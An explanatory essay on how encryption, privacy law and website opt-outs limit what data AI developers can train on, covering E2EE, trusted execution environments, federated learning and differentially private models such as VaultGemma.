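# Privacy law, encryption and AI training data: who can train capable models, and what the models learn

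## What models are trained on, and the three barriers to using it

Large language models power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build them by running a learning program over a very large collection of text, and often images, sound and video as well. Much of the world's writing could go into that collection, but three barriers keep a good deal of it out. Encryption hides private messages from the companies that carry them, privacy law restricts what anyone may do with information about people, and many website owners refuse to let AI companies use their pages. If some companies can get data that others cannot, these barriers may limit who can train a capable model. They may also limit what models learn, since whole kinds of writing are missing.

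### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The program compares each prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual token more likely. It does this trillions of times. Nobody has to label the data. A model has to learn some chemistry to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so developers want varied text as well as a lot of it.

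A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training fixes that with much less data, chosen more carefully. Developers train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They ask people which of two answers is better and train on the preferences. They also set tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, and instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences for post-training.

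In practice the training stages overlap. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for programming research, describes a fine-tuning mix in which about 30% of the data repeated material from an earlier stage, so that the model would keep what it had already learned. The developers also saved trajectories, the step-by-step records of the model's attempts at tasks, and used them as training data in the next round of fine-tuning.

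### The kinds of data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official form covers public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from online sources, user data and synthetic data.

Public web pages are the oldest and best documented of these sources. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. Common Crawl says it holds more than 10 petabytes and adds a crawl of over two billion pages about once a month. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. The archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and the large labs also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's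 ClaudeBot.

The web's share of training data has shrunk. C4, which Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019, contains cleaned web text and no code or mathematics. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that code and mathematics made up 15% of the first-stage training data for SmolLM3, an open model from 2025.

Other material comes from private holders. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions partnerships that can provide access to non-public archives and metadata. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports licensing deals with rightsholders and "acquired physical texts".

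Models are also trained on what users write. Developers can crawl public social network posts, and a company that runs a network can train on its posts directly. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and Google lists chats with its Gemini apps as a source of training data. Sessions with coding agents are a newer kind of record, which can contain the user's request, the files, the commands the agent ran and any errors. Anthropic trains on coding sessions when users allow it, and may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased versions of Claude.

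Finally, synthetic data comes from a model or a program. Arcee, a developer of open models, gives unusually full figures in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Its data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens for pretraining: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The supplier made the web text by having a model rewrite existing text, so a large part of this synthetic data still derives from web pages.

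OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say how much of their leading models' training data came from each source, so nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. OpenAI and Anthropic both tick the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. Their answers about user data are also hard to compare. OpenAI ticked yes for interactions with its other products but no for interactions with the model itself, while Anthropic ticked yes for both. AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin, has graded these training-data summaries from A+ down to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+. AIAL found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models that it thinks need one but for which it could find none. These gaps matter for any argument about who has the better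 data, because the companies don't disclose how much user data went into their frontier models.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of restricted data often run together three questions:

1. Can the developer read the data? Encryption, a login page or a block on automated visitors may prevent it.
2. May the developer use the data? That is a matter of law, chiefly privacy law and copyright.
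3. Will the holder let the developer have it? The holder could be a website, a publisher or a technology company with its own users' messages. It may refuse outright, name a price or write a ban into its terms.

Any one of these barriers can block access to the data even if the other two don't. Suppose every member of a family group chat agreed to let the messaging company train on their messages, and the company wanted to. If the chat were end-to-end encrypted, only the family's devices would hold the keys, so the company couldn't read the messages or train on them until someone exported a readable copy.

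Sometimes the only dispute is whether the law allows the data to be used. Dayton Children's Hospital uses an application called Abridge, which records and transcribes conversations with patients. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports on a class action alleging that the hospital let the vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. If the allegation is right, the vendor had access to the full conversations and the hospital was willing to share them.

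A holder's refusal can also keep data out of training on its own. Google's crawlers copy public pages for its search engine, and Google offers publishers a control called Google-Extended that keeps those pages out of Gemini's training. A site about bridge engineering that uses the control may contain nothing private, and Google already has the text. Google leaves the site's pages out of training because it has given publishers the choice, whether or not a law would have compelled it to. An opt-out like this is only a machine-readable request, and a crawler that ignored it could still read the page.

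Refusals that have legal force are often based on copyright. Copyright lets the author of a work control who copies its wording, and the author can sell or license that control. Privacy law gives rights to the person the information describes, no matter who wrote it down, and it also covers facts, which copyright does not protect.

### Personal data and memorisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is secret. A forum post under a nickname qualifies if someone could work out who wrote it. The European Data Protection Board expects forums, news sites, social media and personal blogs to contain personal data, and it applies the GDPR to anyone who collects that data by scraping, the automated copying of web pages. It set out this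 position in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it put out for consultation in July.

Companies that scrape data usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that permits processing without consent if it passes a three-part test. That ground is not enough by itself for special category data (health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters), because the GDPR forbids processing such data unless one of its listed exceptions applies.

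Regulators also worry about what a model might reveal after training. A model mostly keeps general patterns, but it can store some passages closely enough for a user to extract them, which researchers call memorisation. A personal detail from an obscure page might then appear in an answer to a stranger. The EDPB counts measures against memorisation among the safeguards that can help a developer pass the legitimate interest test.

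### One remark in five places

A patient might write "My Crohn's disease came back in March and the new drug isn't helping" on a public forum, in an end-to-end encrypted message to a friend, in a webmail message or in a chat with an AI assistant. She might also tell a doctor, who writes it in her hospital record.

| Where the remark is | Who could train on it | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
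| Public forum post | Anyone with a crawler or a copy of a web archive | EU rules on health data; the forum's opt-out signal or terms |
| End-to-end encrypted message | Nobody outside the conversation | The platform has no key |
| Webmail message | The mail provider | The provider's own commitments; privacy law |
| Chat with an AI assistant | The company that runs the assistant | The user's settings; privacy law |
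| Hospital record | The hospital and any vendor it admits | Health-privacy law; the hospital's closed systems |

The forum post is the easiest to read but, in Europe, among the hardest to use lawfully. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that processing health data is generally banned unless the person gave explicit consent, which a scraper has no feasible way of getting, or a narrow exception applies. The EDPB leaves some room for sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally while trying to avoid it. Moving the forum's threads behind a login would also raise the technical barrier, at least for crawlers that respect logins. Anthropic does not collect pages that need a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA test, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

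In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) stress that end-to-end encryption should prevent a platform from learning even whether a message contains a particular word. They wrote in March 2025 that end-to-end encrypted messages on the major platforms were still off limits for AI training, but warned that companies short of good training data might reconsider.

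Webmail feels just as private to the person writing, but the provider can read the text, and the main barrier to training on it is the provider's own promise. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to use Gmail content to train the models behind Gemini without permission. But if someone with a personal account chooses to share that content with the Gemini apps, the apps' own terms apply, and Google may train on it.

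Whether a company trains on conversations with its assistant depends largely on a setting. OpenAI can train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and business customers are opted out by default, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up button on an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic trains on chats only if the user allows it. A user who later withdraws permission can keep old and new chats out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove chats from models it has already trained.

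Hospital records are subject to the strictest rules, though even these allow some uses. US law lets hospitals release patient data that they have de-identified. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to do this. Either an expert determines that the risk of recognising anyone is very small, or the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers. The EU has passed a regulation to open health records to research and innovation. According to *EHDS Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, most of those provisions take effect in March 2029, and researchers will have to work inside secure environments from which they can take only non-personal results.

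These protections no longer apply once someone shares the same information elsewhere. If a friend pastes an encrypted message into a chatbot, a different row of the table applies. The same is true when a patient tells ChatGPT about her diagnosis, but whether OpenAI may train on it depends on how she shares it. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises never to train its foundation models on medical records that users connect, or on conversations that draw on those records, whatever the user's training setting. If she types the same diagnosis from memory into an ordinary chat, OpenAI may train on it unless she has turned that setting off. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT.

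## End-to-end encryption: data the platform cannot read

As long as the patient's remark about her Crohn's disease stays inside an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company that carries it has no readable text to train on. But companies also use "encrypted" for weaker arrangements in which they hold the keys and can still read every message.

### Who holds the keys

Encryption turns readable text, called plaintext, into scrambled text, called ciphertext. In practice, only someone with the right key can turn it back.

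| Kind of encryption | What it covers | Who holds the keys | Could the platform train on the content? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In transit | The trip between a user's phone and the company's server | The phone and the server | Yes. The server decrypts whatever arrives |
| At rest | Stored copies on the company's disks | Usually the company | Yes. The company can decrypt its own copies |
| End-to-end (E2EE) | The whole trip from sender to recipient | Only the sender's and recipients' devices | No, unless a device sends it a readable copy |

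Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers on the network, and encryption at rest protects it from someone who steals a disk. A company can use both and still read all the data, and it often has reason to. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that cloud servers need unencrypted data for search, analysis and AI training, unless the provider uses expensive and unusual techniques.

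US regulators have acted against companies that blurred these differences. Knodel and colleagues describe a mortgage company that advertised its customers' data as encrypted but encrypted it only while customers were sending it. The company settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Zoom also settled after it advertised end-to-end encryption that it did not provide on all calls.

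Even a service with real end-to-end encryption can leave readable copies elsewhere. WhatsApp encrypts chats end to end, but it also offers a backup option that does not. As of early 2025, Apple did not encrypt iCloud storage end to end by default. Users could turn on end-to-end encryption for most of their data, but not for mail, contacts or calendars.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the patient sends her remark to a friend through an E2EE app.

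1. The friend's phone has already created a secret key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the messaging company passes on to the patient's phone.
2. The patient's phone uses the public key to help scramble the message, and sends the ciphertext to the company's server.
3. The server forwards the ciphertext to the friend's phone. It has no key that would open it.
4. The friend's phone uses its secret key to recover the original words and displays them.

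Modern apps keep changing the keys so that someone who steals one cannot read earlier messages. The company still learns who wrote to whom, when, how often and roughly at what length, because E2EE services generally leave this metadata unencrypted.

Cryptographers call the central guarantee confidentiality. Given a message's length, the company cannot feasibly use the ciphertext to guess any property of the content noticeably better than chance. If the company estimates a 50% chance that the patient mentions an illness, the ciphertext gives it no reason to change that estimate by more than a negligible amount.

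E2EE protects messages between the two phones, but each phone holds them as readable text. The company usually writes the app too, and the encryption would not stop the app from secretly sending the company a plaintext copy. Knodel and colleagues give several reasons why E2EE is still worth having. Many companies choose it because being unable to read messages protects them in a data breach and wins them customers. Security experts also examine popular apps closely, and would be much more likely than ordinary users to notice an app that leaked plaintext. Encryption therefore prevents the company from training on the messages its servers carry, but keeping the plaintext on phones out of training depends on the company's behavior and on outside scrutiny.

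### Why training a shared model breaks the guarantee

Knodel and colleagues, a group of cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers at New York University and Cornell, first published their argument in 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They hold that a company cannot train a "shared model" on E2EE content and still provide E2EE. A shared model is one that people other than the sender and recipients may use, as with any public chatbot. The argument has three premises:

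1. E2EE confidentiality protects every derivative of a message as well as its wording. A derivative is anything mathematically correlated with the content, apart from its length.
2. A model trained on messages is a derivative of them. The training program needs plaintext, and it sets the model's parameters partly according to that text.
3. People outside the conversation use the shared model, so they receive answers that depend in part on messages nobody sent them.

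If all three hold, outsiders learn something derived from the messages, which E2EE rules out.

The claim about derivatives follows from the cryptographic definition, but no major messaging app fully complies with it. Signal, for instance, can show link previews, which require a third party to handle the link. Knodel and colleagues accept such features if they expose strictly limited content and users can turn them off. They don't extend the exception to AI assistants, which may process a large share of a conversation. They also decline to set a threshold, so a company that wanted to train on a small sample of messages could argue that this was another minor exception.

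Memorisation partly supports the claim that a model is a derivative of its training data, and researchers have sometimes been able to tell whether a particular text was in the training set. But the claim would hold without this evidence, because training on a private message slightly changes the model's parameters even if the model never repeats the message.

One message among trillions of tokens may change a model too little for anyone to notice, and differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training, can limit that influence. Knodel and colleagues argue that this still falls short of E2EE, which is all or nothing. Differential privacy would match it only if the permitted influence were zero, and then the developer might as well leave the messages out. The company therefore can't describe its service as E2EE, even though a stranger might learn very little about the patient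 from a model trained with strong protections.

### Consent for a group, and a model for one person

One participant's consent can give a platform messages that other people wrote, because end-to-end encryption does not stop a recipient from passing a message on. Suppose one member of an eight-person family chat turns on a setting that lets the messaging company train on the conversation. She is entitled to read the messages, and her phone can upload them without breaking the encryption. But the other seven lose the confidentiality of what they wrote, and they may not know it.

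Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, raises a similar case. WhatsApp shows people a promise about encryption when they start a group chat. Green asks whether that promise still describes what happens to their data if a friend in the group turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages to WhatsApp. Knodel and colleagues add that legal consent is built around individuals, and one person usually can't consent for another. They want AI features in E2EE apps to stay off until users opt in, and app makers to consider the group's consent.

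If all eight agreed, the objection would be much weaker, since everyone entitled to the messages would have chosen to share them. But the family may have discussed a cousin who isn't in the chat and hasn't agreed. A member who later changed her mind could stop future training, although Knodel and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to delete someone's data from a trained model.

If the patient's messages train a model that only she can query, nobody else receives anything derived from them. Knodel and colleagues think a per-user model can be compatible with E2EE if the company keeps each user's data strictly separate and protects any processing done off the phone. Because keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would cost too much, they suggest that the phone store the messages and supply the relevant ones with each question, with the model keeping nothing afterwards.

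This exception is of little use to a developer looking for training data, because a model that learns from one patient's chats and answers only her can't improve the company's general assistant.

### Processing on the phone

If the phone runs the model, messages don't have to be sent to a server for processing. In early 2025, Apple Intelligence handled simpler tasks with a model of about three billion parameters stored on the device. Larger commercial models can have hundreds of times as many. Green points out that many phones are much less powerful than the latest iPhone, so companies will want to send harder tasks to their servers.

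In theory, the server could use fully homomorphic encryption to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, which would preserve the E2EE guarantee. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that develops the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way would cost about $5,000 per word. Companies have turned to special hardware instead.

### Trusted execution environments

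A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor. The server's owner supplies the electricity and the building, but the chip is meant to prevent the owner from seeing the data inside or changing the program. Meta uses TEEs for a WhatsApp system called Private Processing, which can summarise a user's unread messages. The exchange works roughly like this:

1. The phone asks the server to prove which software it is running.
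2. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs a statement containing it. This is called attestation.
3. The phone checks the fingerprint against the software it expects. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.
4. The software there decrypts the messages, runs the AI model and sends back an encrypted summary.

WhatsApp's version runs on AMD processors and Nvidia chips. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), an analysis of Meta's system, reports that the design should keep the text from the server's operating system and Meta's administrators. It also describes Side Chat, an announced feature that would let a user privately ask Meta AI about a WhatsApp conversation. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for one-to-one conversations with its assistant. The Cross-Border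 Data Forum calls the protection architectural rather than contractual, because Meta has given up the technical ability to read these chats.

Apple built its own version, Private Cloud Compute, for tasks too hard for the phone. The servers run only approved software, delete the user's data after answering, and send each new request to a different random machine. Apple also records fingerprints of its server software in a public log, which makes it hard to change the software unnoticed.

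Green called Apple's approach "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". It gathers a lot of valuable data in one place, and its security depends on Apple getting complicated software and hardware right. He still thought it much better than sending plaintext to an ordinary AI company's servers, where employees can presumably log in.

Meta's experience supports the worry about complexity. The security company Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after the chip had fingerprinted it. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to add a program that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. Because of another flaw, an attacker who broke into one TEE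 once could have kept reusing its signed statement to set up a fake server that users' phones would trust.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous, and that the flaws came from Meta's implementation rather than the approach. But the system is largely meant to keep out Meta's own staff, and one of the serious flaws would have let an employee in. Trail of Bits also notes that AMD's technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, which matters because Meta runs the system.

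Privacy advocates put more weight on these limits. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg, who has also written about the subject for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the foundations are shaky, especially against an opponent as powerful as Meta. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, find AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, they doubt that TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem. Barczentewicz is more favourable, arguing in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that Apple could let outside app developers use its private cloud without adding much to the risks people already accept when they give apps access to their data.

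Whether a company collects training data through a TEE depends on what leaves the TEE. If the software returns a summary to the user and deletes the rest, the company can offer an assistant inside private chats without collecting any training text. In principle, a company could also train a shared model inside a TEE. The hardware might hide the messages during training, but strangers would then query the finished model, and Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, warn that it could reproduce messages it had memorised.

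### Messages that users hand over

Someone can also send a message to an assistant without any of these protections. Meta promised in *Privacy Matters* (2023) not to train on private messages with friends and family unless "you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AIs. When Knodel and colleagues examined WhatsApp, a user could call the assistant into a chat by typing its name, and it could read only the messages that mentioned it or replied to it. Meta could train on those messages, and users could not opt out.

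Because of the words "or someone in the chat", each person's privacy depends on everyone else's habits. Suppose each person in a chat of eight has an independent 10% chance of enabling an assistant that reads the whole conversation. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A member who refuses to use an assistant gains little, since the chance that at least one of the other seven enables it is still 52%. In a chat of 20 people, the chance that at least one person enables it is 88%.

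The 10% is only an illustration, but even a 2% chance per person would expose about one eight-person chat in seven. Both calculations assume that people decide independently. If people who like assistants tend to be in the same chats, the average risk per chat is lower.

People have also exaggerated this risk. In October 2026, WhatsApp users shared a false warning that Meta's AI was about to gain access to all their conversations (Carballeda, 2026, *Non Meta IA ne va pas se mettre à lire vos messages*).

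### Agents that read the inbox

Agents widen the gap, because a user can give one standing access to an inbox and never think about individual messages again. *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, describes a plug-in that connects ChatGPT's Mac app to Apple Messages. Apple encrypts iMessage conversations end to end, but the Mac has to decrypt them for the user to read. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*).

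Operating systems can reach the same text without any plug-in. Microsoft's Recall takes screenshots of a Windows user's apps every few seconds. In May 2025 Signal responded with a setting, on by default, that hides its chats from those screenshots (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). Google and Apple have since released AI features that can read an app's contents, partly by analysing the screen. In November 2026 Signal updated its phone apps to limit that access by default as well (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

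Messages that an AI assistant reads aren't necessarily used for training. Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data. But if a user sends a request from Apple Intelligence to ChatGPT while logged in to an OpenAI account, her ChatGPT training setting applies. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several companies planned to train on private messages that their agents or similar tools accessed. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, then obtained commitments that they would not.

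### Instagram removes its encryption option

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would end end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, and Instagram stopped supporting it after 8 May. Meta explained that "very few people were opting in" and pointed users who wanted encrypted messages to WhatsApp.

Critics blamed Meta for the low uptake. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) points out that the feature was off by default and available only in some regions, and EFF notes that turning it on took four steps. In 2022 Meta had said it was working to make E2EE the default on both Messenger and Instagram. The low uptake therefore shows that few people looked for the setting, but it is weak evidence of how many would have kept encryption if it had been on by default.

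*Revealed*, by the British consumer group Which?, reports that Instagram keeps standard encryption and that Meta can now potentially read direct messages. This is a change only for chats in which people had turned on end-to-end encryption, since Meta could already read the others.

Meta's published terms don't clearly settle whether it may train on these messages. Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records a change to Instagram's privacy policy that lets Meta use information from people's activity, such as posts, comments and audio, to develop and improve its AI. Meta's promise about messages with friends and family is narrower. Social Media Today reported that a spokesperson repeated it in late 2025. After the removal, Open Magazine's *Your Instagram DMs Are No Longer a Safe Space. Here’s What Changed* noted that Instagram had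 previously ruled out training on direct messages, but that the company wouldn't say more about its reversal.

Removing encryption makes it technically possible to train on the affected chats, but it doesn't show that Meta is doing so. It also isn't strong evidence of a plan, since by Meta's own account almost all Instagram messages were already readable, and to train on those Meta didn't need to remove a feature that hardly anyone used. Sifaoui mentions other possible motives, including content moderation, police requests and a US law on intimate images published without consent, whose duties for platforms took effect 11 days later. She says nobody has established whether the timing was deliberate.

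Meta gave up its plan to encrypt everyone's Instagram messages by default, which would have prevented it from reading any of them. Like webmail users, Instagram users now depend on the company's promise and on privacy law.

### Who gains and who loses

When a large messenger adopts E2EE by default, its users gain protection from data breaches, prying employees and governments that demand messages from the company. Widespread use also helps dissidents and journalists. Having an encrypted app on a phone would be suspicious if only activists used them, but billions of people use WhatsApp.

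End-to-end encryption deprives child-safety investigators of a source of evidence. According to Sifaoui, Meta's internal analysis projected that default E2EE could cut its reports to the main US clearing house for child abuse material by around 65%. The British children's charity NSPCC welcomed Instagram's decision for this reason. According to The Nightly's *Major change to Instagram DMs as Meta moves on security*, the privacy group Big Brother Watch replied that encryption is also one of the main ways children can keep their data safe.

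When a messenger encrypts chats by default, its owner loses a huge collection of everyday conversation that rivals never had and could not have copied. In that respect, default encryption narrows the gap between AI developers that own large messengers and those that don't. But it also makes AI features harder to build. Meta needed specialised chips and an outside audit to offer message summaries in WhatsApp, and a small messaging company would find these much harder to afford.

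Apple and Google are in the strongest position because they make the phones' operating systems. In May 2026 they brought E2EE to RCS, the successor to text messaging, for chats between iPhones and Android phones (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). Phone networks and other companies that carry those messages can't read them, but an Apple or Google assistant may be able to once they appear on the screen, if the user's settings allow it.

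## Training on data without collecting it

A company that can't collect people's private text, or has promised not to, may still be able to train a model on it. The two main techniques protect against different things. Federated learning keeps the raw data on the phone or in the hospital and sends only changes to the model. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. A developer can use either alone. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, used federated learning for years before adding a formal differential privacy guarantee in 2022. Google later applied differential privacy to text it had already gathered in its own data centres.

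### One round of federated learning

Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from what people type on their phones, which differs from Wikipedia and is often too sensitive to store centrally. A keyboard also handles a message before any messaging app encrypts it. A round goes like this:

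1. The server picks a random group of phones, normally ones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own text.
3. Each phone sends back its updated parameters, but not the text.
4. The server averages the results, weighting each phone by its number of training examples. A phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100.
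5. The average becomes the new model, and the next round begins.

The updates can still reveal what a user typed, because each phone computes its update from that text. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model with separate parameters for each word. Training changes only the parameters for words the user typed, so the update reveals which words those were.

Averaging the participants' updates obscures what each one reveals, and a cryptographic method called secure aggregation can stop the server from seeing any individual update. But the average can still reveal training data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) acted as an ordinary participant who sees only the shared model before and after a round, and recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word. Spain's data protection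 agency, the AEPD, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. European privacy law may therefore still apply to data that never left the phone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record, such as the patient's forum post about her Crohn's disease. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete "My Crohn's disease came back in" with "March". M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

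Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

If ε = 1, then e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose training without the post would produce a model in S 1% of the time. Ignoring δ, training with the post would produce one between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time, so someone who examines the model learns little about whether the post was in the data. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,980, which would allow a 1% chance to become a certainty. The formula alone therefore guarantees little privacy at that level, though real leakage is often much smaller than it allows.

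Developers usually achieve the guarantee by changing the training step. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would improve its predictions on a batch of examples, and applies it. The private version adds clipping and noise:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each example.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. This is clipping, and it means that no example can shift the total by more than C.
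3. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the model.
5. A separate calculation tracks how much of the privacy budget all the updates have used.

The noise hides a pattern that appears in only one example, but a pattern that appears in thousands of examples adds up and remains detectable. The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches give a cleaner signal.

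### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

VaultGemma, released by Google in September 2025, is a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its training data was the 13-trillion-token mixture used for Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, for a very small model. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to trade computing power, privacy and quality against each other, and the best recipe was a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

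The table shows percentage scores on three tests, next to an ordinary Google model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers concluded that privately trained models now perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had newer data and a newer training recipe than the private model, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between them.

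VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation when researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some of the text.

However, the guarantee covers one sequence, not one person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can learn one that occurs in many. The patient's single forum post has strong protection, but if she wrote about her illness every week for years, her posts as a whole would have much weaker protection. Copies also weaken it. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14 and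 the factor from 7.4 to 1.2 million, though most documents appeared fewer than three times.

The loss of rare facts also makes models less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles on science topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those Wikipedia articles existed.

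In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them, even after 900 total repetitions. These thresholds come from a small test and don't transfer directly to VaultGemma, which was trained with very large batches and learned some recent facts at ε = 2.

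Fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy takes less computing power, but it can hurt quality badly. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79.5% to 48.3% at ε = 8. Tightening the privacy budget to ε = 3 lowered accuracy by only another two points. Fine-tuning this way also leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

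Much of this loss comes from the guarantee working as intended. If private records are valuable because they contain details that appear nowhere else, a strong guarantee keeps those details out of the model.

### Google's keyboard

Google combines federated learning with differential privacy in Gboard. By 2023 it required differential privacy for every new federated language model in the app, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

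Google's newest federated learning system drops a central feature of the original method, which kept training text on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that encrypt the text and upload it. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the text, and they run inside trusted execution environments, the sealed processor areas that WhatsApp also uses for AI features. Users therefore have to trust that hardware, despite its known weaknesses. Google now defines federated learning by the control people have over their data rather than by where the computation happens.

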